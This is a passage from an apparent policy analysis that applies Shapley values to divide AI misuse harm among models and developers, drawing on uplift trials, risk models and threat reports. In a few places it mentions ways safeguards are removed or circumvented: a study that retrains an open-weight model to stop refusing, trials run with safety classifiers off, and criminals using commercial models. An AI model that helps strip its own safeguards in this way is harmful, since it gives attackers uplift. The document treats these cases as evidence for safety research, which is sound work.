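Whether the developer gains from the copy depends on how a regulator uses the shares. If no model's share may exceed 5 units, C exceeds the limit without the copy, but C and C′ each stay within it. If developers pay according to their total shares, C's developer pays more because the copy raises its total by 1.5 units, and A's and B's developers pay less. Han and colleagues proved that in games with substitutes, an owner's total rises with every copy and approaches its standalone figure, which is 12 units here. The first copy has the largest effect, and a second would add only 0.85 units.

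Researchers who study data markets worry about copying because sellers in these markets want large shares. *A Marketplace for Data* gives an example in which two sellers offer identical data and each receives half the money. If one of them lists the same data twice, that seller's share rises to two thirds. The paper proposes shrinking each payment according to how similar the seller's data are to everything else on offer. Copying then lowers the seller's share from about 0.18 to 0.09. However, the payments no longer sum to the total, and the paper proves that no rule can both pay out the full total and resist copying if the sellers are anonymous.

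Han and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Banzhaf value, which is the average amount a model adds to every possible set of the other models, with each set weighted equally. In the running example, C's Banzhaf value is (12 + 6 + 3 + 3)/4 = 6. Adding one copy of C leaves the developer's total at 6, a second copy reduces it to 4.5, and further copies bring it closer to zero.

Lowering the total of anyone who copies is useful when the shares are payments, because sellers then have no reason to copy. When the shares are harm, it lets developers reduce their totals by releasing copies. C's developer could release ten identical models in all and reduce its total to about 0.12 units, although attackers would still do 12 units of damage. The penalty for similarity has the same flaw. Dividing harm requires a rule under which copying does not change the developer's total.

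The Owen value has this property if the analyst groups the models by developer. It averages only over orders in which each developer's models appear consecutively. C and C′ are then always adjacent, and whichever comes first adds what C would have added, while the other adds nothing. Together they get C's original share of 6.5, or 3.25 each, and the shares of A and B return to 2 and 3.5. A regulator should still apply any limit to the developer's total, because each copy looks half as harmful as C did.

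Grouping also prevents a developer from lowering its share by releasing a copy of a model that complements another. If Q's developer released a copy of Q, the developer's total under the ordinary Shapley value would fall from 5.5 to 4 and P's share would rise from 4.5 to 6, because either copy of Q could be combined with P but no other model could replace P. With Q and its copy in one group, the shares stay at 5.5 and 4.5.

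However, the Owen value depends on who owns what. If B's developer bought C's, the two models' combined share would fall from 10 to 9 and A's would rise from 2 to 3, with no change in what attackers could do. Conversely, a company could try to raise its combined share by splitting its models among subsidiaries. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) studies this tactic in data valuation under the name "shell company attack". A regulator would have to group models by who controls them rather than by the name on the licence.

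Open-weight models add a practical difficulty, because anyone can upload a near-copy anonymously. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes handling near-copies of training data by clustering items that look alike, keeping one representative of each cluster, and dividing the value among the clusters. In tests on synthetic data, people who submitted duplicates received 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times after clustering. The same approach could treat a thousand re-uploads of C as one model. Clustering can't detect a developer that divides its work into dissimilar parts, so Burnat and Davidson recommend using other evidence for that case, such as links between accounts.

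### Models built on other models

Many models are built from other models. Suppose a base model adds 2 units of harm on its own, and a fine-tuned version (one trained further for a particular purpose) raises the total to 10. The fine-tuned version could not exist without the base model, so its standalone contribution is zero.

The ordinary Shapley value averages each model's contribution over both orders. The base model adds 2 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 6. The fine-tuned model adds 0 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 4. But the base model cannot come second. *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Faigle and Kern, 1992) proposed averaging only over feasible orders. Here that leaves one order, which gives the base model 2 units and the fine-tuned model 8.

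Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, compare two ways of handling such dependence. In the first, some players can't contribute anything without permission from others. This permission value produces the 6 and 4, because the fine-tuned model is useless without the base model. In the second, dependence restricts the order in which players can arrive, which produces the 2 and 8. Both approaches show dependence as arrows between players, but in opposite directions, so an analyst who copies a diagram from one into the other will reverse the dependence.

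The choice matters more when there are many fine-tuned versions. Suppose nine developers each release an equally harmful version, and attackers need only one.

| | Base model | Each fine-tuned model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, all orders | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| One version, feasible orders only | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Nine versions, all orders | 9.2 | about 0.09 | 10 |
| Nine versions, feasible orders only | 2 | about 0.89 | 10 |

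Averaging over all orders assigns nearly the whole total to the base model, because every harmful version needs it and no single version is essential. Averaging over feasible orders keeps the base model's share at 2, however many versions appear. Under the second method, a developer could release a base model with weak protection against retraining and have most of the harm attributed to others.

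The better choice depends partly on how much harm attackers could have caused with the base model alone. If they could easily have done the fine-tuning themselves, they could soon have caused nearly 10 units, so the base model's standalone contribution is close to 10 rather than 2. Either method would then assign nearly all of the harm to the base model. The 2 and 8 split makes most sense when the fine-tuning took scarce skill or data that attackers didn't have.

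One intermediate rule, *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), keeps only the feasible orders but gives some of them more weight. If one of two equally harmful versions has three times the weight of the other, it comes last three times as often, so the shares of the 8 units become 2 and 6 instead of 4 and 4. Lee, Liu and colleagues recommend varying the weights to see which shares are unstable. A follow-up, *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026), penalises unlikely orders without excluding them. Lee, Tang and colleagues applied this method to language models, using people's preferences from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and found that the same models received very different values under different priority settings. An analyst who uses such weights should publish them, because they can decide the result.

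### Who counts as a player

So far only models have had shares of the harm, but it also depends on the criminals who use them, the firms that host them and the companies that supply safeguards. Game theorists call anyone with a share a player. Adding players changes every share, sometimes by a lot.

| Players | A | B | C | Added player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three models only | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | – | 12 |
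| With the criminal group | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 8 | 12 |
| With a hosting firm that C needs | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| With a supplier of safeguards for C | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | −1.5 | 9 |

The criminal group receives two thirds of the total because no model does any damage without it, whereas the models can partly replace one another. Adding more models of the same kind would raise the group's share. Many people will find that sensible, since the group commits the crimes, but it doesn't help a government that wants developers to fund defences. The result also depends on how the analyst counts criminals. If the group counts as one player, it and C split the top 3 units equally, with 1.5 each. If its ten members count as separate players and all are indispensable, C's part of those 3 units falls to about 0.27.

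*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), a blog post that recommends the method for charity evaluation, shows the same dependence in a vaccination example. A charity that sends reminders is credited with 250,000 vaccinated people when the government is one player. If the analyst treats the government as ten indispensable agencies, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, although it sends the same reminders to the same people.

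A hosting firm affects the risk when a model is too large for attackers to run themselves. In the table, C is useless without one particular host, so C and its host have equal shares, and A and B have larger shares than before because C has become less dependable. If many firms could host C, each firm's share would be close to zero and C's would return almost to 6.5. A host therefore deserves a separate share mainly when attackers would struggle to replace it, or when it could block abuse that the developer can't see.

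Safeguard suppliers have negative shares because they reduce harm. The supplier in the table cuts C's standalone harm from 12 units to 9. The Shapley value splits credit for this 3-unit reduction equally between the supplier and C's developer, so C's share falls from 6.5 to 5. If the safeguards counted as part of C, the developer would get credit for the whole reduction and C's share would be 3.5. Counting them this way seems better if the aim is to encourage developers to buy protection.

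For a levy on developers, the most useful division treats developers as the only players and builds everyone else's behaviour into the harm function. The resulting shares measure only how much of the harm each developer accounts for, given how attackers, hosts and suppliers behave, and do not imply that the attackers are innocent.

The players can also be risk factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the Shapley value to divide the added risk among four factors: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per attack. Because these factors multiply, the paper divides the logarithm of the risk. For the criminal group that went from ten attempts with a 5% chance of success to fifteen with an 8% chance, this would attribute 46% of the increase to extra attempts (log 1.5 / log 2.4) and 54% to the higher success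 rate (log 1.6 / log 2.4). No factor consistently contributed the most across the paper's nine scenarios, though the number of attempts never did. The estimates behind these results came mostly from language models playing the part of experts, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the risk.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Shapley value to the actions of interacting agents, measuring how much each set of actions raises the risk above a safe baseline. Nobody seems to have published a Shapley division of real misuse risk among AI models or their developers.

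### Shapley shares and single decisions

The closest example is a hypothetical case in Sempere's post, in which ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it freely. The first release does all the damage, which Sempere puts at 10 million units. If any one person had not released the model, the others still would have, so each person's leave-one-out contribution, which Sempere calls counterfactual impact, is zero. Each person's Shapley value is one million units.

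Sempere argues that Shapley values also lead to better choices. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or separately fund projects worth 10 each. If they choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs both donations. Donors who maximise counterfactual impact will therefore choose it and produce 15 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so maximising Shapley values would lead them to fund the separate projects and produce 20.

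The advice fails once Bob has paid for his half of the joint project. Alice's $1,000 would now add 15 units there and 10 elsewhere, but her Shapley value for the joint project is still 7.5, so following it would lead her to choose the worse option. The remedy is to treat Bob's payment as fixed and count only people who have yet to decide as players. Alice is then the only player, and Sempere acknowledges that with one player the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value. The Shapley value therefore offers no improvement over the counterfactual value when one person decides alone.

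Developers usually face Alice's problem, because they can't change which models are already on the market. Suppose A and B are available and C would bring benefits that offset 5 units of harm a year. C's Shapley share is 6.5, so a regulator who compared that with the benefits would block the release. But C would add only 3 units to the harm attackers already do, so blocking it would make society 2 units worse off. When models are complements, the Shapley share can instead be smaller than the harm a release would add. If Q is available and P would bring benefits that offset 6 units of harm, the regulator would allow P's release because its share is 4.5, although it would add 9 units of harm.

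Another objection is that the Shapley value gives weight to hypothetical worlds in which some of the models are missing. All of A's 2-unit share comes from orders in which A arrives first, when attackers have neither B nor C. A's developer could fairly complain that it is being assigned risk based on a situation that ended years ago. Leave-one-out contributions also rely on hypothetical worlds, but each differs from the real one by a single model, so evidence about it is easier to find. The Shapley value needs estimates for worlds with only one or two models, which get further from anything an analyst can observe as the number of models grows.

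Supporters sometimes claim too much for the Shapley value. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a forum post that builds on Sempere's, calls it "indisputably correct" for situations with cooperation. But AI developers are mostly competitors, and they did not agree to produce harm together and divide it up. Han and colleagues note that when players are substitutes, they may have no incentive to join forces. The case for using Shapley shares among developers therefore has to rest on the axioms, which are reasonable conditions for dividing a total. A developer who rejects the result can be asked which axiom it would give up.

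## Estimating overlap between models from evidence

The harm figures for A, B and C are invented. To divide real misuse risk, an analyst needs estimates of five things:

- the total harm that all available models add
- the harm each model would add on its own
- how far the models can replace one another
- which models attackers can get, and which they prefer
- how much safeguards reduce the help that attackers receive

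Nobody seems to have estimated all five for the same set of models. Several kinds of evidence each cover part of the list.

| Evidence | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Expert forecast of risk if AI reaches some ability | The total for all models, v(N) |
| Trial of several models against no AI | The combined uplift of those models |
| Trial of one model against no AI | That model's standalone uplift |
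| Comparison of a new model with an existing one | The difference between the two models' standalone uplifts |
| Quantitative risk model | Expected harm at a given level of ability |
| Threat report | Which models some attackers used |

Trials and comparisons measure success at tasks, not harm. To estimate harm from their results, an analyst also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often, and how much damage each successful attack would do.

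### Forecasts of the total

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives a direct estimate of the total for biological misuse. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their answers would change in 13 scenarios about what language models could do. The median expert gave a 0.3% probability, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

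The rise of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year. Suppose five equivalent models have reached this level and an attacker needs only one of them. Each model's leave-one-out contribution is zero, because the other four would remain. Each model's Shapley share is 1.2/5 = 0.24 points, or at least 240 expected deaths a year. If contributions are counted in release order, the first model adds all 1.2 points and the others add nothing.

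The 1.2 points are only a rough estimate of v(N), because the 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast, not a forecast for a world without AI. It already allows for some chance that AI would reach the virologists' level. If an expert thought that chance was 10%, an overall forecast of 0.3% would imply a risk of (0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5)/0.9, or about 0.17%, if AI fell short. The rise to 1.5% would then be 1.33 points. Even that figure would leave out any harm from weaker models, which attackers would have in both cases.

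Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities described in the survey between 2030 and 2040, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. The 1.5% forecast is therefore the more relevant of the two, but experts who misjudged the pace of AI may also have misjudged its consequences.

The survey also covered safeguards, in a separate scenario where AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, but because the estimate combines them, it's unclear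 how much of the reduction would come from the AI companies.

The figure also does not measure how much a single developer's safeguards would reduce the total. If one of the five equivalent developers made its model perfectly safe, attackers would use the other four and the total would stay at 1.2 points. The safe model's Shapley share would fall to zero, and each of the others would rise to 0.3.

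### Trials with human participants

Trials can replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements. In the largest trial in a physical laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

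Very few participants in either group completed the sequence, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The hypothetical criminal group succeeds in 5% of its ten attacks a year without AI. If the same ratios applied to that group, AI would add 4.2 units of harm a year at the central estimate, with an interval from a reduction of 2.6 units to an increase of 16.2.

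Participants in this study could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, switch between them, and use several at once. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The study therefore estimates the group uplift from these models with weakened safeguards, and the result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the text that participants received, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. These percentages are not a sound basis for dividing the group's uplift, because they don't show what participants would have achieved without one company's models. The amount of text is a poor measure even of how much AI helped, since people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task for which Hong and colleagues tested this.

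The trial probably understates what current models add. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen suitable materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of them lacked manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore have been as high as 12/29, or 41%, rather than 21%. Bad advice from the models accounted for part of the failure, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

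AI helped much more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This result also measures the models' combined effect, since participants could compare answers from several companies' models. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be useful for misuse.

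Zhang and colleagues came close to testing one model's contribution by accident. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, and they added it to the models on offer. They found no significant effect on the results. This would be expected if the new model mostly duplicated the old ones, but only 11% of participants used it, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier uplift studies, including one that reported separate ratios for two of Anthropic's models: 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. If performance without AI counts as 1, Opus 4 added 1.53 and Sonnet 4 added 0.70. If the two are pure substitutes, they add 1.53 together, and Sonnet 4's Shapley share is 0.35. If their uplifts are additive, they add 2.23 together, and Sonnet 4's share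 is 0.70. The study gives no figure for people who had both models, so its results fit either case. Another study in the list anonymised its models, which makes attribution impossible.

To measure the overlap between models X and Y, a trial needs four groups: one without AI, one with X, one with Y and one with both. If s is each group's success rate, the overlap is

s(X) + s(Y) − s(both) − s(neither).

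For models A and B in the running example, the overlap is 8% + 9.5% − 9.5% − 5% = 3%. That equals A's entire uplift, so B can fully replace A. Zero overlap would mean that the uplifts are additive, and negative overlap would mean that the models are complements.

Such a trial would need many participants. An ordinary uplift estimate compares two success rates, while the overlap combines four, so its variance is about twice as large for the same number of people per group. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group. Measuring the overlap of two models with the same precision would take about 150 people in each of four groups, or 600 in total. Their own trial turned out to be too small because far fewer participants succeeded than they had expected. Testing every combination of five models would require 32 groups.

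### Comparing a new model with existing ones

Developers more often compare a new model with those already on the market. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They first trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained separate versions to perform better at biology and hacking. Removing the safeguards is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, since attackers can do the same training.

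In biology, the retrained model was usually the best of the open-weight models tested, but another open-weight model already performed about as well as the original gpt-oss on most tests. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On four tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

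The comparison estimates how much one model adds to those already available, which is the right quantity for a release decision. But it measures ability rather than harm, and a few extra points on a test might mean no extra harm or might mean the model can supply the last step an attacker was missing. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage.

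For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what attackers could get from o3. If attackers can get past the public version's safeguards, o3 is a close substitute for gpt-oss. If they can't, the scores understate what gpt-oss adds, because attackers can remove its safeguards.

In the hacking tests on simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Two models that both score zero may differ greatly in how close they are to succeeding, so these scores don't show whether one could replace the other. The scores are also out of date, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by September 2026.

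In a newer comparison, the developer of a new model, Beam, used human participants to test whether releasing it would add to the risk. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices with Beam and ten with the existing model Kimi K3 each developed a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, without any laboratory work. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one outlier had a large influence on it. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but that conclusion needs support from other evidence because no participant worked without AI.

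Even a large trial of this kind would leave the overlap unknown. If Beam and Kimi K3 helped people equally, they could be perfect substitutes, or each could help with problems that the other couldn't solve. Evaluators could get a first indication by recording which tasks each model solves. Suppose X solves 40 tasks out of 100, Y solves 50, and 55 are solved by at least one of them. They have 35 solved tasks in common, so Y can replace most of what X offers. If 90 were solved by at least one of them, they would have none in common. This method doesn't account for how people use the models, but evaluators often have the necessary data already.

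### Quantitative risk models

A risk model can turn test scores into estimates of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the research group SaferAI and its collaborators used scores on two hacking benchmarks to estimate how AI changes the four risk factors described earlier. In seven of the nine attack scenarios, they estimated a higher risk if all attackers had full use of the best AI available than if they had no AI.

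In these estimates, the level for the "best AI available" came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark and from an OpenAI system on the other. The results therefore estimate the harm from a group of models whose safeguards don't work, rather than from one company's model.

An analyst could adapt such a risk model to estimate v(S) for any set of models by taking the set's highest score on each benchmark and calculating the expected harm at those scores. If one model has the highest score on both benchmarks, the others add nothing to the estimate. With a single benchmark, the models are always pure substitutes, because only the highest score in the set affects the estimate.

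When the same method uses two benchmarks, models can come out as complements. Suppose X helps the criminal group make 15 attempts a year instead of 10, and Y raises its success rate from 5% to 8%. At 20 units per success, expected harm is 10 units without AI, 15 with X, 16 with Y and 24 with both. X alone adds 5 units and Y alone adds 6, but together they add 14, because the number of attempts is multiplied by the success rate. Their Shapley shares are 6.5 and 7.5. Whether two models are substitutes or complements can therefore depend on whether they help with the same part of an attack.

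The estimates are very uncertain. Nine human experts assessed one ransomware scenario, and language models simulating experts assessed all nine scenarios. For the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI made attackers less dangerous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* attributes this partly to AI tools that mislead attackers and partly to the way the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. An analyst who used such figures directly in a Shapley calculation could give a model a negative share of the harm, even though attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help them.

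### Evidence from threat reports

Researchers who run trials or build risk models have to assume which models attackers use. Threat reports, in which AI developers and security companies describe attacks, provide some evidence about this. In October 2025, Axios reported on a Russia-based influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had previously disrupted an attacker described in one of Anthropic's reports, which suggests that the attacker used both companies' models.

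Some attackers don't know which model they are using. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a private AI that runs on their own hardware, but Google found that it relied on several outside AI products, including Gemini. The seller of such a service can switch customers from one model to another without the customers making any decision. Services like this make models closer substitutes than one would expect from what attackers know about the models.

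These cases show that some attackers have several models, but the cases are a biased sample. A developer can see what people do with its own models and usually learns about other models only when users mention them. Nobody sees what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group has a wider view because it combines data from Gemini with its own research and investigations of break-ins by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Its evidence about Gemini will still be much more complete than its evidence about competitors' models.

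To see how large the bias can be, suppose that out of 100 attackers, 40 use only X, 40 use only Y and 20 use both. Each developer independently catches 30% of the attackers on its own model. At least one developer catches an attacker who uses both models with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so the developers catch about 24 attackers who use one model and 10 who use both. Attackers who use both make up 30% of those caught, but only 20% of all attackers. However, both developers catch only about 2 of these 34 attackers. If the developers identified attackers who use both models only by comparing lists of names, they would put the proportion at about 5%.

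The number of reported incidents is an even worse basis for dividing harm between developers. If X's developer improved its monitoring and caught 60% of attackers instead of 30%, its reports would contain twice as many cases without any change in the harm. Allocating harm by incident count would penalise the company that looks hardest for misuse and assign none to open-weight developers, who have no accounts to monitor.

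Security companies that don't develop leading models provide a partial check. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found several criminal operations that relied on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in campaigns lasting several weeks. This is good evidence that criminals could get access to Claude Code and found it useful, but it doesn't show how much less they would have achieved with another coding agent.

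Better evidence would come from following attackers after they lose access to a model. Suppose attackers currently add U units of harm with a model, a fraction d of them would switch to another model, and those who switch would add r times as much harm as before. If the rest go back to working without AI, the model's leave-one-out contribution is

U × (1 − d × r).

In the running example, the group adds 12 units with C, would certainly switch to B, and would add 9 units with B, which is 0.75 times as much. C's contribution is therefore 12 × (1 − 0.75) = 3 units. If the chance of switching were only 60%, C's contribution would be 12 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.75) = 6.6 units. Developers could estimate d and r by sharing information about the groups they ban and checking whether the same groups appear on other models. They would still lose track of attackers who moved to open-weight models on their own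 computers.

### How much the assumed overlap matters

Since the evidence on overlap is thin, an analyst should calculate the shares under more than one assumption. The table shows A, B and C's Shapley shares if their harms are additive, if they are pure substitutes, and averaged across the two cases, assuming both are equally likely.

| Assumption | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
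| Either case equally likely | 4 | 6.25 | 9.25 | 19.5 |
| Pure substitutes | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 12 |

The standalone figures are the same in every row, but the total more than doubles from the bottom row to the top, and A's share triples. So a regulator that knows only how dangerous each model is alone can't set a levy in units of harm with any confidence.

The percentages change much less. C accounts for 44% of the total if the contributions are additive and 54% if the models are substitutes, while A accounts for 22% and 17%, respectively. If good evidence showed that the total was 12 units, and tests showed only that the models' standalone contributions were in the ratio 6:9:12, the shares would be 2.7, 4 and 5.3 in the additive case and still 2, 3.5 and 6.5 with pure substitutes. So when models aren't complements, a reliable estimate of the total can matter more for dividing it among them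 than a precise estimate of the overlap.

Overlap matters much more when deciding whether to restrict one model. With total harm fixed at 12 units, withdrawing B would prevent 4 units if the models' harms are additive and none if the models are substitutes. Forecasts like the Forecasting Research Institute's can therefore be useful for a levy but give almost no help in deciding which model to restrict.

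Complements are an exception, because their relative strength can be a very poor guide to their shares. Model P from the earlier example adds no harm alone. Dividing the 10 units that P and Q add together in proportion to standalone harm would therefore give P nothing, although its Shapley share is 4.5 units.

Uncertainty about which model is the most dangerous has to be handled by calculating the results for each possibility and then averaging them. Suppose B would add 9 units alone and C 12, or the other way round, and tests leave the two possibilities equally likely. The total is 12 in either case, and the expected shares are 2 for A and 5 each for B and C. Giving B and C their average figure of 10.5 and calculating once would produce a total of only 10.5 and shares of 2, 4.25 and 4.25. It would also give B and C leave-one-out contributions of zero, when the correct expected value is 1.5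 each.

The mistake arises because attackers use whichever model turns out to be better, so averaging each model's figures before picking the higher one gives too low a result. The analyst should therefore calculate the shares for each plausible set of figures and then average the shares.

### Sampling orders when there are many models

Repeating the calculation for many sets of figures takes longer as the number of models grows, but the analyst can use a random sample of the orders in which models can be added instead of all of them. For each sampled order, the analyst adds the models one at a time and records how much each raises the total. The average of a model's increases estimates its Shapley share.

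Suppose the first three random orders of A, B and C are these:

| Random order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The exact shares are 2, 3.5 and 6.5. Sampled shares always sum to the total, even after a single order, because each row does.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it requires four times as many orders. C adds between 3 and 12 units depending on the order, with a standard deviation of about 4. The standard error of C's share is therefore about 0.4 units after 100 random orders and about 0.04 after 10,000.

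Pairing each order with its reverse can reduce the error further. When C comes early in one order and adds a lot, it comes late in the reverse order and adds little, so the average for the pair varies less. In this example, 50 such pairs give a standard error of about 0.2 units, half the error of 100 independent orders.

Sampling still requires a value of v for every set of models that comes up. For 20 models, the error bound in *A Marketplace for Data* implies 15,000 orders, which could involve up to 300,000 values. A formula or a risk model can supply these, but human trials can't. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks to measure the combined effect of one set.

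The analyst can account for uncertain evidence in the same calculation by repeatedly drawing a plausible harm function and estimating the shares under it from many orders. How much the shares vary between harm functions shows how much they depend on the evidence, and using more orders does not reduce that variation. If A, B and C are equally likely to be additive or substitutes, C's average share is 9.25 units, but its actual share is either 12 or 6.5, and only better evidence about attackers can determine which.

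## Turning attributed risk into limits for single models

A per-model threshold is a limit on the risk or capability of one model, beyond which its developer must add safeguards or stop. To derive one, a regulator needs to know R, the maximum expected harm from all models together that society will accept. Suppose R is 9 units a year. Attackers with access to A, B and C add 12 units a year, so the regulator wants per-model thresholds that would bring the total down to 9 and keep it there.

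Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, similarly define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society accepts from AI systems. They argue that regulators should set it through a democratic process. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. That rule doesn't cap the total number of accidents, since twice as much flying would allow twice as many. Limits on single AI models can have the same weakness, because the total risk they allow can grow with the number of models.

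For now, R is mostly hypothetical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 companies' safety policies and found that none stated its tolerance as probability times severity.

### From tolerated harm to a capability limit

The idea of deriving capability limits from risk limits comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk limit might cap how many percentage points a model can add to the likelihood of a costly cyberattack. Such limits are more principled than capability limits, but it is harder to measure whether a model meets them. The paper therefore recommends using risk limits to help set capability limits, then relying mainly on the capability limits when making decisions.

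The criminal group in the running example makes ten attempts a year, and each success causes 20 units of harm, so each percentage point of success adds 2 units a year. If a model may add at most 9 units, it may raise the group's success rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, from 5% to 9.5%. Suppose experts judge that every ten points on a hacking benchmark add one percentage point to the success rate. The capability limit is then a benchmark score of 45. If the model may add only 3 units, the limit is a score of 15.

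Better safeguards allow a higher capability limit. Campos and colleagues say that any two of the tolerated risk, the capability limit and the required safeguards determine the third. C adds 12 units, so its safeguards would have to remove a quarter of its harm to meet a limit of 9, or three quarters to meet a limit of 3. Campos and colleagues say a developer that can't achieve this must pause development.

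Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried this calculation for real cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They started from an estimate that cybercrime would cost about $500 billion a year without AI. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to restrict access and misuse enough to cut the model's harm to about 1.5% of what public access would cause.

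The 1.5% is a rough figure. The $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, most of the other inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own judgements, and the calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. Their finding that public access would exceed $1 billion is more reliable, because it holds across that range. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to calculate a limit.

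These calculations do not determine how much of the tolerated total one model may use. Campos and colleagues compare risk tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. *CENTRY* similarly divides an organisation's risk budget among its datasets, hardware and models. But if five developers each used society's entire budget, the expected harm could be up to five times what society accepts, or more if their models were complements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists measuring the risk that accumulates across the ecosystem as an unsolved problem.

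### How overlap changes the limit

When models are pure substitutes, the total harm equals the largest standalone contribution, so limiting each model's standalone harm to R also limits the total to R, however many models exist. If R is 9 units, A and B pass with 6 and 9 units, and C, with 12, fails until its developer cuts its harm by 3.

If the models' harms are additive, their limits have to sum to R. If R is 9 units, three models could have 3 units each, and adding a fourth would reduce each model's equal share to 2.25. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly says that a limit covering a smaller part of a risk has to be stricter. Its example is rocket launches, where three limits of 30 in a million together allow a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

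| Relationship between the models | Standalone limits that hold the total to R | Three models, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure substitutes | R for each model | 9 each |
| Additive | Limits that sum to R | 3 each, if equal |
| Complements | Neither rule is enough | – |

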